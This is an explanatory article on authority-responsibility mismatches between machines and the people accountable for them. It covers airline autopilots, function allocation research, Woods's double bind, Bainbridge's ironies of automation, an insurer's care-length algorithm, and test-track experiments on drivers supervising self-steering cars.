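# Authority-responsibility mismatches when machines act and people answer for the outcome

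## Authority, responsibility and the division of work between people and machines

An authority-responsibility mismatch exists when one agent carries out a task and another is accountable for the outcome. The standard example is an airline flight. Before departure, the pilots load a route into the flight management system, the computer that holds the flight plan, and the automation can fly the aeroplane along it from just after take-off until landing. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) cites a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate that automation was in use for 90 percent of flight time. The captain is still accountable for the whole flight.

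Aviation law assigns responsibility for a flight to the pilot in command. In the United States, the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes that pilot "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft. For airline flights, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) specifies that this includes the safety of the passengers, crew, cargo and aeroplane. Neither passage makes an exception for when the autopilot is on. The British Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.2010 Responsibilities* is more explicit, making the pilot-in-command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", which covers flight by a first officer as well as by an autopilot.

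Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, distinguish authority from responsibility. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) says an agent has authority for a task if it is required to execute it, and responsibility if it is designated as accountable for the outcome to an organisation, a regulator or a court. The autopilot therefore has authority for holding altitude and heading, while the captain has responsibility for both. The captain is the operator, the person who supervises or uses the machine while it works. The airline is the deployer, the organisation that puts the machine to use and sets the captain's job.

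Authority in this sense is narrower than in the rule books. When the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) gives the pilot-in-command "final authority" over the aircraft, it means the power to command, which no autopilot has. The autopilot performs a task that the captain can take back. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026) covers a conference talk in which Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, said that a person can delegate authority to automation and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome.

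"Responsible" is the more troublesome word, because ordinary English uses it for at least four things. All of them can turn up in the story of one flight:

- The captain is responsible for checking the fuel requirements before departure. This is a duty, and it exists even if the flight goes perfectly.
- Ice on a sensor was responsible for the autopilot's disconnecting. This is causal responsibility, and ice can have it.
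- A captain who ignored a low-speed warning in order to finish a conversation is responsible for the stall that followed. This is moral responsibility, the sense in which a person deserves blame.
- The airline is responsible for the injured passengers' medical bills. This is liability, a legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty, and it can fall on a company whose staff did nothing wrong.

A captain who descends too far because of a false altimeter reading has helped to cause the resulting accident but may deserve no blame for it. When human-factors researchers use "responsibility" without qualification, they mean accountability, which is closest to duty. A person has it before the flight leaves, and it determines whom the airline, the regulator or the court will question if something goes wrong. Whether that person also deserves blame or owes anyone money must be argued separately.

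### How designers have divided the work

Function allocation means deciding which functions go to people and which to machines, such as having the autopilot hold the altitude. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff that had not been peer reviewed, describes the aim as making the most of each side's strengths while limiting the effect of its weaknesses. In the review's account, the process starts with two questions: whether full automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. Designers can seldom answer yes to both, so most work is split between people and machines.

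Work can be divided very finely between people and machines. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) describes flight decks on which the automation controlled every aspect of the trajectory except the target altitude, which the pilot set by hand each time an air traffic controller issued a new one.

The best-known early method for dividing work between people and machines is a list comparing their abilities. It comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), a research plan for American air traffic control. The ten psychologists who wrote it stated the designer's problem as "What should men do and what should machines do?" In the version that Dickerson and colleagues reproduce, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing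 a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines are faster and more powerful, and are better at routine work, storing information briefly, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. A designer using the list assigns each function to whichever side does it better.

The list in the 1951 report compared people with "present-day machines", and it now looks dated. Dickerson and colleagues think it may no longer have a role in allocation decisions, since some AI systems now match or beat people at tasks that once looked uniquely human. An older complaint is that the list measures people in machine terms. One of the 1951 report's reviewers made a version of this complaint before publication, warning that human output is not always a simple function of input.

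The list leaves out accountability, partly because the psychologists writing in 1951 had no separate term for the person who answers for the result. The report has a section on the "Division of Responsibility Between Men and Machines", and its foreword discusses giving machines the "responsibility for monitoring". A machine cannot be held to account, so "responsibility" there can only mean the job, which later researchers call authority.

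Later researchers replaced the two columns with a scale. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale has ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. At levels in between, the computer might suggest an action, act if the person approves, or act unless the person vetoes it in time. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rated the stages of a task separately, so that a system could rate high on gathering information and low on deciding what to do. Scales of this type have dominated the field. Dickerson and colleagues found that 112 of the 123 works in their final set, which excluded research on driving, discussed one.

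The Office of Inspector General set out a simple four-level scale for airliners. Adding the accountable person to each level takes no research.

| Level | Autopilot | Auto-throttle (engine power) | What the pilots do | Accountable for the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-flight | On | On | Program the flight in advance | Pilot in command |
| Tactical auto-flight | On | On | Direct changes of heading, speed and altitude from a panel | Pilot in command |
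| Manual | Off | On | Fly by hand, with guidance from the preprogrammed flight directors | Pilot in command |
| All automation off | Off | Off | Fly by hand without that guidance | Pilot in command |

The last column is the same in every row, which may be why scales of automation leave it out. But what the captain answers for varies a great deal, from what the pilots do by hand in the bottom row to the behaviour of a program in the top row.

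A system's level of automation can mislead even about who is deciding. Feigh and Pritchett point out that people sometimes keep overriding a highly automated system and do the task themselves. Conversely, a system that only gives advice ranks low on the scale, but its advice is in effect an order if procedures oblige the crew to follow it or the crew are too busy to check it. The scale describes what the machine can do, so determining the person's actual part in the work requires other information.

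Much automation has been designed by automating as many functions as the technology permits and assuming that a person will pick up the rest, rather than by following a list or a scale. Bailey named this practice "leftover allocation" in 1982. Standard processes in well-defined conditions are easy to automate, so the rest tends to be whatever is rare, ambiguous or badly timed. Many autoflight systems, for instance, are not rated to control an aircraft in an unusual attitude, or when ice may have built up on vital sensors, so pilots have to handle those situations. The leftover tasks may also not form a sensible job. Feigh and Pritchett object that a person with an incoherent set of tasks can neither coordinate the information needed for them nor adapt them to a common purpose.

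Comparison lists, automation scales and leftover allocation all start from what the machine can do. Managers dividing work among people also ask who will answer for each part. Feigh and Pritchett argue that skipping this question holds machines to a lower standard than human colleagues. The machine only has to be able to perform the function, and often only in expected conditions.

In a cockpit, the designer cannot decide who is accountable, because the law has already made the captain accountable. This is less true of a new operation in which duties could be assigned to either the pilot or the controller, and Ijtsma and colleagues treat responsibility there as something to allocate separately from authority. Even where the law has fixed who is accountable, the designer still chooses what that person will have to answer for. A poor choice can leave the person in what David Woods in 1985 called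 a double bind, where the only practical options are to accept or reject the machine's output as a whole.

### Taskwork and teamwork

Dividing a job among agents also adds the work of coordinating them. Feigh and Pritchett call this coordination teamwork, and call the activities needed to meet the work's goals taskwork. Getting the aeroplane down to the runway is taskwork, while talking to the other pilot, programming the autopilot and waiting for another agent to finish are teamwork. The taskwork is the same however the designer divides it, but the teamwork depends on the division. A division that looks sensible when each function is considered separately may therefore need more coordination than the people in it can supply.

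The third row of the table shows how this happens. The pilot controls the aircraft's pitch, its nose-up or nose-down angle, through the control column, while the auto-throttle controls engine power. These functions are assigned separately, but they affect each other. When the auto-throttle changes the speed, the pitch changes too, and the pilot has to correct for a change that the pilot did not make. Programming the automation can be worse, because the work comes in bursts. If an air traffic controller orders a new route, the crew may have to enter much of it into the automation while also answering the controller and finding the right charts. A designer who counts only the hand-flying that the automation removed will miss this work.

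Ijtsma and colleagues used a simulation of traffic arriving at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport to measure some of the coordination that dividing authority requires. The model had three flight crews and one air traffic controller, and the researchers tried five ways of dividing authority between air and ground for eight groups of actions, such as speed control and lateral control. Every simulated agent acted instantly and without error, so any coordination came from the division of work. Excluding the exchanges required for monitoring, the agents had to pass the most information when the work was split about equally between air and ground. An agent with authority for everything did not need to request information that others had set.

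The simulation counts exchanges but doesn't measure how hard each one would be for a tired controller. It does show that a design can create a need for coordination regardless of people's training or temperament. When the agent accountable for a task is not the one doing it, the teamwork also includes monitoring, which the 1951 psychologists already doubted people could do well.

### Software agents and divisions of work that move

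These methods mostly assumed that a designer would divide the work once, in advance, but that was already changing in factories and control rooms. Dickerson and colleagues describe an assembly task in which a system tracked a worker's completion times and errors, gave the robot more of the work when the worker slowed down or made too many errors, and restored the original split when performance recovered. Authority moves back and forth within a shift, but the method does not transfer accountability with it.

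Since 2025, software agents have taken this further, and into industries without human-factors departments. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands in a programmer's codebase, in February 2025, and OpenAI released its coding agent Codex that May. Similar agents now work through many-step tasks in offices and clinics, where a person might once have handled each form or letter. An autopilot receives named functions such as altitude, heading and speed, but a software agent usually receives a goal and works out the steps as it runs, so nobody can decide beforehand whether a person or the machine should do each one.

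The programmer who approves an agent's code change, or the clinician who signs a letter the agent drafted, will often have to explain it afterwards. In aviation, a written rule establishes who that person is before the flight. An office that uses an agent to process invoices may have no such rule, and may find out who was accountable only when a payment goes to the wrong place.

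## How a mismatch arises and why it traps the operator

A mismatch arises whenever someone hands over a task but keeps the responsibility for it, and people do this all the time. For example, a captain is responsible for a landing that the first officer flies. This seldom causes trouble, because the captain can ask about the plan, suggest a lower speed or take the controls. The mismatch becomes a trap when the person responsible can only accept the other agent's work as it is or reject it entirely.

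In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods explained how a designer can create that position without intending to. His example was an imaginary "computer consultant" that resembled the expert systems of the time, which diagnosed infections or equipment faults. The user starts a session and supplies the data the program asks for. The program then offers a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user either acts on it or overrides it.

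The designers of such a program judge it by whether its solutions are usually correct. They leave the user to collect the data and catch the bad solutions, which the program can't do. In Woods's account, the user becomes an interface between the program and the world, and the program controls the exchange. But the user still answers for what happens to the patient or the plant.

The user may override the program in principle, but Woods asked whether the user has that authority in practice. Someone who took little part in reaching a solution will struggle to amend it, and so can only accept or reject it. Woods saw a great danger that some users would always reject the program's output, finding or even creating grounds for calling it unreliable, while others would leave the decision to the program whatever the circumstances, because the consequences for them of a mistaken override would be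 too serious.

Woods quoted an example from chip design, where a program lays out the wiring of an integrated circuit but leaves five wires unplaced. The engineer is supposed to fix this, but doesn't know why the program put the other wires where it did, and so has to rethink the whole problem. An experienced designer ends up choosing between letting the machine do all the work and doing all of it alone.

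### Why the choice becomes all or nothing

Woods noted that the evidence a person needs before rejecting a solution depends on the costs and benefits of the possible outcomes. A little arithmetic shows how this can produce both of the habits he described. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a probability *q* that the program's diagnosis is wrong. Accepting a wrong diagnosis would cost the doctor *A*, in blame or lost standing, and overriding a right one would cost *R*. If the doctor's own diagnosis is right whenever the program's is wrong, overriding has the lower expected cost when

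*q* × *A* > (1 − *q*) × *R*, which is the same as *q* > *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If the penalties are equal, the doctor should override when the program is more likely wrong than right. If the hospital punishes a mistaken override nine times as heavily as a mistaken acceptance, the doctor needs to be more than 90 percent sure that the program is wrong. If the penalties are reversed, the threshold falls to 10 percent.

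Suppose the doctor cannot tell the program's good diagnoses from its bad ones. Then *q* is the program's error rate for every patient, so the formula always gives the same answer. The doctor therefore accepts every diagnosis or rejects every diagnosis, depending on the penalties. Even a diligent, unbiased doctor would do this. A doctor who can sometimes spot a bad diagnosis will do better, and experiments can measure how often people manage that.

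The arithmetic so far assumes that the doctor is always right when the program is wrong, but a doctor can rightly doubt the program and still have no better answer. If the doctor's own diagnosis is right only half the time when the program's is wrong, the threshold for overriding the program under equal penalties rises from one-half to two-thirds. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) pointed out in *Behind Human Error* that the user can therefore be wrong in hindsight in three ways: by rejecting correct advice, by following wrong advice, or by rightly distrusting the advice and then failing to solve the problem unaided. Whoever judges the case afterwards knows the outcome, which the user did not know when deciding.

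A user who solves the problem independently and compares the result with the program's does the job twice, which removes much of the reason for having the program. When the two answers differ, the user must still decide whether to accept or reject the program's.

Woods observed that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally pass on authority and responsibility together, and the specialist becomes the main problem solver. A cardiologist who takes over a patient's care chooses the treatment and answers for it. A program can choose the treatment too, but it can't answer for anything, so the responsibility has to stay with some person or organisation. Woods's argument doesn't require that to be the user, but the user ends up responsible because they are the last person involved in the decision.

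Developers in the 1980s tended to treat a user's reluctance to adopt a program's solutions as a problem with the user. Woods quoted, with some disapproval, a published suggestion to let physicians enter facts they considered important even if the program did not use them. He thought reluctance was very often a symptom of a poor fit between the person's part of the work and the machine's. On that view, a physician who refuses to use the program may be reacting sensibly to being left with responsibility but little authority.

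This argument concerns a hypothetical system, and the evidence behind it was thin. Woods cited observations of the double bind with simpler decision aids and, from a report on a steel mill, with automation that failed to address the operator's new role as a supervisor. Nine years later, Woods and colleagues still described the research on splitting authority from responsibility as "limited but consistent".

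The argument is also weaker where users have more than two options. A programmer can change three lines of an agent's code and keep the rest, and a clinician can correct one paragraph of a drafted letter. Neither is in a double bind as long as they can repair the faulty part separately. The five unplaced wires were a small fault, but the engineer couldn't repair it without understanding the whole layout. A programmer is in much the same position if they have to work out why an agent restructured forty files before they can change one.

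### How misplaced trust becomes human error

Woods described what happens to users once they have the machine. In their 2014 review of function allocation, Feigh and Pritchett traced the problem to the design stage, where a machine is judged only on whether it is fit to have authority, and nobody asks who will answer for the result.

The rest of their account follows from that omission. Unless someone has proved the automation safe in all foreseeable operating conditions, a person remains responsible for what it does. If that person can't oversee it knowledgeably, they can only trust it. People with no concrete basis for judging whether the automation is correct often trust it too much or too little. When this leads to an accident, others see the misplaced trust as human error, even though it came from how the designer divided the work.

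Over-trust and under-trust correspond roughly to Woods's two habits of giving up the decision and rejecting everything. Feigh and Pritchett add how the habit is labelled afterwards, which matters because an airline that finds human error will probably retrain the pilot, while one that finds a badly divided job has a reason to divide it differently.

Getting the general level of trust right would not solve the problem. If a program is correct 95 times in 100, a user who trusts it to exactly that degree still doesn't know which five outputs to refuse. Time pressure makes this worse. Feigh and Pritchett cite pilots' reports of being pushed into relying on the machine's decision during emergency alerts because they could not do all the necessary thinking themselves at that moment.

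The missing accountability also affects how the machine behaves near the limits of what it can do. Feigh and Pritchett note that automation does not worry about consequences and has no motivation to live up to its obligations. A human colleague in unfamiliar circumstances will generally keep trying to get a good result, while automation stops working properly outside the conditions it was built for. The responsible person therefore also needs to know where those limits are, which the original test of fitness does not cover.

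Feigh and Pritchett's argument applies only to operators who could not have overseen the machine knowledgeably. A captain who has a clear warning, time to act and full control of the aircraft, but carries on regardless, has made an error that the design of the job does not explain. An investigator therefore has to establish what the operator could have known and done before deciding whether the argument applies.

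### Counting mismatches over Schiphol

Ijtsma and colleagues used their simulation of traffic arriving at Schiphol to find out how much extra work mismatches create. They combined the five ways of dividing authority for the eight blocks of actions between the flight crews and the controller with five ways of dividing responsibility, and ran all 25 combinations.

The two sets of divisions follow the same pattern. At one extreme, the controller has all eight blocks. The crews then take on three (control of the vertical profile, the aircraft's configuration, and lateral control), followed by speed control and then management of the lateral profile. At the other extreme, they have all eight, including the handling of abnormal situations. The following table shows the number of blocks that one side carries out and the other answers for.

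| Blocks the crews carry out | Crews answer for 0 | Crews answer for 3 | Crews answer for 4 | Crews answer for 5 | Crews answer for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Only five of the 25 combinations have no mismatch. In the worst case in the bottom row, the crews carry out everything while the controller answers for everything, so all eight blocks are mismatched. If the crews carry out four blocks and answer for three, the only mismatch is in speed control.

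Whenever an agent performed an action in a mismatched block, the software created a monitoring action for the agent responsible. The amount of monitoring therefore depends on both how many blocks are mismatched and how often their actions occur. In one run with a single mismatch, the controller had three periods of heavy monitoring, starting about 100, 180 and 480 seconds in. The last began just as an especially busy period of the controller's own tasks was ending.

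Ijtsma and colleagues then added each agent's monitoring to its other tasks. Giving the crews more to carry out reduced the controller's own tasks, but the total demand on an agent depended more on how responsibility was allocated than on how authority was. A controller who hands over a task but still answers for it has to monitor the task instead of doing it. A designer who counts only the tasks each agent carries out will miss this monitoring and conclude that the controller's workload has fallen.

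The result is partly built into the method, since the researchers wrote the rule that every mismatched action needs monitoring. Their totals also count watching an action and performing it as one action each, though the two may not be equally demanding for a person. The monitoring actions were placeholders that showed when somebody would need to look and what information they would need, but did not model the monitoring itself.

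The simulated agents did everything perfectly, including monitoring, and checked every mismatched action the instant it happened. The simulation therefore leaves out most of what makes monitoring hard. A real controller might check only every third action, or look too late because another crew is calling, and so do less monitoring than the simulated agents but find the job much harder. The simulated agents also could not be caught in a double bind, because they never had to decide whether to accept doubtful work. The study measures the work that a mismatch creates but does not test Woods's two habits.

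Other aviation researchers have treated mismatches as something to measure early in design. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) lists them, along with workload and interruptions, among eight issues to consider when assessing a division of work. Johnson's earlier study for NASA, *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, compared four ways of dividing an airliner's arrival and approach between pilot and automation, from highly automated to mostly manual. It counted the pilot's monitoring due to mismatches separately from other monitoring.

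### Responsibility, authority and ability

The captain who answers for a first officer's landing is party to a mismatch, and so is the engineer with the five unplaced wires. A rule from research on highly automated cars helps to separate the two. Flemisch and colleagues proposed that a person's ability should be no less than their authority, and their authority no less than their responsibility:

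responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability here means the skill and resources needed to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. Time counts as a resource, so a driver's ability can collapse within a second. Authority means what a person is allowed to do, including taking control back from the machine, so it is broader than being assigned a task.

The captain passes this test because responsibility for the landing does not exceed the captain's authority or ability to take it over. The engineer fails on ability, because permission to change the wiring is of little use without knowing why the program placed it where it did. Woods's users are mostly in the engineer's position, with the right to override the machine but not the means to use that right well. An operator who had the means but no right to intervene would fail on authority, and would need a change of rules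 more than better information.

Flemisch and colleagues knowingly broke their own rule in HAVEit, a European research project on automated driving. If the driver was asleep or would react too slowly in an emergency, the car could take control and brake. The driver could still override it, even though the driver's ability had fallen below what the situation required. The designers accepted this because liability law and regulation at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

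In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) restated the rule for AI systems in general: a person's responsibility should be commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system. The original inequality sets only an upper limit on responsibility, whereas "commensurate" also counts against giving a person too little responsibility for a system they could easily have controlled. They are concerned with moral responsibility, but a designer can apply the original inequality to accountability without settling who deserves blame.

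The inequality is less exact than it looks. Flemisch and colleagues admit that people can seldom put a number on responsibility in advance, although a court may divide a penalty 20 to 80 afterwards. Ability and authority also have no obvious unit in common with responsibility. The rule works better as a question about one person and one task, such as whether a driver, with the time and information available, could have done what others will blame the driver for not doing.

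### Engines that nobody has to watch

A machine can't be accountable, so someone else is accountable for every task it carries out. Taken literally, the definition of a mismatch therefore covers every automated function, even the thermostat in the cabin.

The concept is still useful, as engine control computers show. On most modern airliners, the pilot moves a lever to ask for thrust, and a full-authority digital engine control calculates and sets the fuel flow while keeping the engine within its limits. Pilots read the engine gauges, but nobody expects them to check the fuel calculations, and they have no manual fuel control to fall back on. Regulators certify the system to work without the pilot's intervention.

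An autopilot is usually less independent than that and needs more supervision. Someone has to monitor it throughout the flight, because the crew must be ready to take over when it can't handle ice or an unusual attitude.

A machine's independence is a poor guide to how severe the mismatch is for the operator. The engine computer decides more on its own than the autopilot does, yet it leaves the pilot with less to answer for. The manufacturer bears most of the accountability for the fuel calculations, which it checked before the engine entered service. The crew answer for how they respond if the engine loses thrust, and they have the training and controls for that. With the autopilot, the operator has to do much of the checking during the flight.

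Proving safety in all foreseeable conditions is hard, but it is easier for a function as narrow as metering fuel. The maker of a software agent that receives a goal and works out its own steps has no comparable list of conditions to test. Until somebody finds another way to prove such agents safe, their users will have to do the checking.

### People who carry out instructions

The definition has the opposite difficulty when a person carries out a machine's instructions. For example, a warning system may issue an instruction to climb that procedures require the pilot to follow. The pilot carries out the climb and answers for it, so authority and responsibility seem to lie with the same agent, even though the pilot did not decide to climb.

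The definition still works if we treat deciding and acting as separate tasks. The machine has authority over deciding, the pilot has authority over moving the controls, and the pilot is responsible for both. The mismatch is in the deciding, and it would also exist if the decision came from a manual.

Woods and colleagues describe an authority-responsibility mismatch at a nuclear plant. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American regulators encouraged utilities to write detailed work procedures, and the managers of one plant required their staff to follow every procedure to the letter. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Workers were in the wrong if they departed from a bad procedure, and also if they followed it and the job failed. Licensed staff could be fined personally for errors. Workers could request changes to a procedure, but this was slow,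 so they developed what the study of the plant called a "covert work system", which one worker described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

A strict duty to obey need not trap the operator. If an airline requires pilots to follow a warning and then stands by any pilot who did so, the pilot knows what to do and has no reason to fear doing it. The nuclear plant's managers demanded obedience but also held workers responsible for the result, so workers had no safe choice when the procedure was wrong.

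### Authority on paper

Organisations can also create a mismatch while denying in their documents that one exists. The American insurer UnitedHealth Group bought NaviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth's program nH Predict estimates how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. According to an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT*, the program uses details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of six million. It then estimates a length of stay and sets a target discharge date.

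The estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days in a nursing home. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, which had hired NaviHealth to manage this kind of care, stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that she was owed thousands of dollars.

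Officially, people make these decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) quotes UnitedHealthcare agreements under which the company's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about the care members receive. NaviHealth told STAT that it used its program as a guide, not to make coverage determinations. If so, the staff had both the authority and the responsibility, so there was no mismatch.

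However, according to a summary of STAT's later reporting in Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, NaviHealth set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected, and employees who did not keep close to its projections risked dismissal. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) adds that the target had earlier been 3 percent, and that the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time.

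An overall target leaves little room for individual patients. A case manager with 60 patients, each with a projected stay of 16.6 days, has about 1,000 projected days in total. If the company applied the target to the manager's whole caseload, the margin would be ten days. One patient who needed ten more days would use all of it, and any further extension would have to come out of another patient's stay.

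The pressure in these reports goes beyond what Woods described. His users feared the consequences of overriding the machine and being wrong. When employees have a target for agreeing with the algorithm, an override counts against them even when they are right. In the doctor's arithmetic, every override would carry a penalty, while accepting a bad estimate would carry little or none. Overriding would then never be the safer choice for the employee, however certain they were that the patient needed more time.

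The courts have not established that this happened. Patients and the estates of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of physicians and made employees follow the program's rigid criteria or risk being fired. UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict. In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had to take the allegations as true to decide whether the case could continue, and it made no finding on them. Federal Medicare law ruled out most of the seven claims, but the court let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied covenant of good faith proceed because it could resolve them by examining the insurance documents. The promise that staff and physicians make the decisions may therefore matter a good deal.

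STAT (2026) reported that a new court order would force UnitedHealth to hand over most of what the plaintiffs wanted, including documents on how NaviHealth trained employees to use nH Predict and assessed their use of it. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* dates the order to 9 March. Those documents could show whether reviewers could disagree with the estimate without losing their jobs.

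## What supervising a machine demands of a person

Amy Pritchett argued in 2024 that a person who is legally responsible for a machine's actions has to watch it closely and often enough to step in as fast as it can fail. She would exempt an airliner's engine computers from this requirement, but not its autopilot or the Autopilot in a Tesla.

The attention, time, information and knowledge that this takes make up the operator's monitoring burden. The agents in the Schiphol simulation carried that burden perfectly, but real people may not. Pritchett wants designers to ask two things about the person they mean to rely on:

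- Given the information available at the time, and what the person knows about the machine, could they tell that it was failing to cope?
- Allowing a reasonable time for the person to react and for the aircraft or car to respond, could they then take control and recover?

If the answer to either is no, a more careful operator would fail too.

### Fitting supervision into the time available

Both questions fit into one inequality:

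time to notice + time to understand + time to take over + time to recover ≤ time until harm

Timing starts when the machine begins to fail or, if the problem is an obstacle, when the obstacle comes into view. Understanding means working out that the machine will not deal with the problem. Recovery lasts from the person's first action until the danger has passed. If the person can't see or hear any sign of the failure, they never notice it, and the inequality does not hold however quickly they do everything else.

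Suppose a car is driving itself at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, under a driver's supervision. The vehicle in front swerves and reveals a stalled van 100 metres ahead, which the car's sensors do not detect. The driver has four seconds to avoid it. The table gives invented but plausible times for that driver and for three variations. All the drivers steer around the van without braking, because braking would change the time until harm.

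| Driver (times in seconds) | Notice | Understand | Take over | Recover | Total | Time until harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road at 90 km/h | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Looking away for the first two seconds | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Watching, but waiting a second longer to see if the car will steer | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Watching the road at 120 km/h | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

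Only the first driver avoids the van. The driver at 120 km/h supervises just as well and still crashes, so telling drivers to pay attention would not prevent that crash. The first driver has only 0.3 seconds to spare. Everyone looks away for longer than that at least once in an hour of driving, and the first driver would crash too if they kept looking away for more than 0.3 seconds after the van appeared.

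Pritchett's research group works backwards in a similar way. It starts from the moments when someone might have to intervene, allows time to react and stabilise the situation, and works out when someone must be looking.

People who supervise machines in offices usually have more time. If an agent prepares payments all day for an evening bank run, the reviewer has hours to catch a wrong one. The number of payments to review matters much more there than the reviewer's reaction time.

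The inequality sets a minimum. If a designer fills it in with an average driver's times, many drivers will be slower than the design assumes. A driver who has spent the past half hour watching a machine is also likely to be slower than one who has spent it driving.

### Why watching is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people get worse at each of these steps once a machine takes over. It deals mainly with industrial plants where operators watch automatic controls. Engineers install the controls because they do the job better than the operator, but then ask the operator to check that the controls are working properly.

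People are bad at noticing things that rarely happen. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's vigilance research, which found that even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when there was very little to see. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. An alarm detects rare events better, but someone then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Operators are unlikely to notice because they stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time, which researchers call complacency.

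The automation can also hide a fault. If a pipe is slowly clogging, the controller may compensate by opening a valve a little further each hour. The readings look normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the operator has much less time to respond.

An operator who has only been watching also takes longer to understand what is wrong. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in quickly must decide without that preparation.

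Operators who only monitor a machine can also lose the skill to control it themselves. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also tend to have to intervene when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than normal. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills.

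Operators therefore get the least practice on machines that seldom fail. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to the people who have it.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that long use of AI weakens the critical thinking and awareness people need to oversee it. On this view, an engineer who stops writing code would gradually get worse at judging an agent's code. The argument is plausible, but this is a position paper that draws partly on studies of other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Nobody yet knows how fast a reviewer's skill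 declines.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies. Her strongest claim, that monitoring for unlikely faults is humanly impossible, does not hold for every job, since a good system of reminders can keep drivers' eyes on the road for half an hour. Experiments have tested what keeping their eyes on the road achieves.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom developed automated driving or worked as test drivers. Each supervised a car that steered itself behind a lead vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the lead vehicle swerved around an object in the lane, either a balloon made to look like a car or a full rubbish bag. The driver then had about three seconds to avoid the object, which had also been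 visible from a bend 14 seconds away.

The 30 drivers in the first experiment got brief instructions to supervise the car, and no reminders. Six steered around the obstacle, but only one did so before the car braked by itself. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at some point, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments the car did not brake for the obstacle, and 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28 percent, hit it. The researchers had tried hard to prevent this:

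- Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual on the car's limits and their duty to supervise, and the car warned them if they looked away for too long. Five of them crashed.
- Sixty drivers had half an hour of training, which covered the car's failure to detect objects in the road. All of them got reminders to watch the road, and half also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of the 30 with the extra reminders crashed, and so did seven of the 30 without them.

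The reminders worked as the researchers intended. None of the 16 drivers in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds, and the five who crashed had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. They crashed because they expected the car to act. Drivers who crashed in the second and third experiments rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. They were in the position of the third driver in the table, who watches the van and waits for the car to act.

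The other 72 percent avoided the object, so it was possible to supervise this car. A manufacturer that asked only Pritchett's two questions would therefore have approved the job, even though 28 percent of supervisors failed at it.

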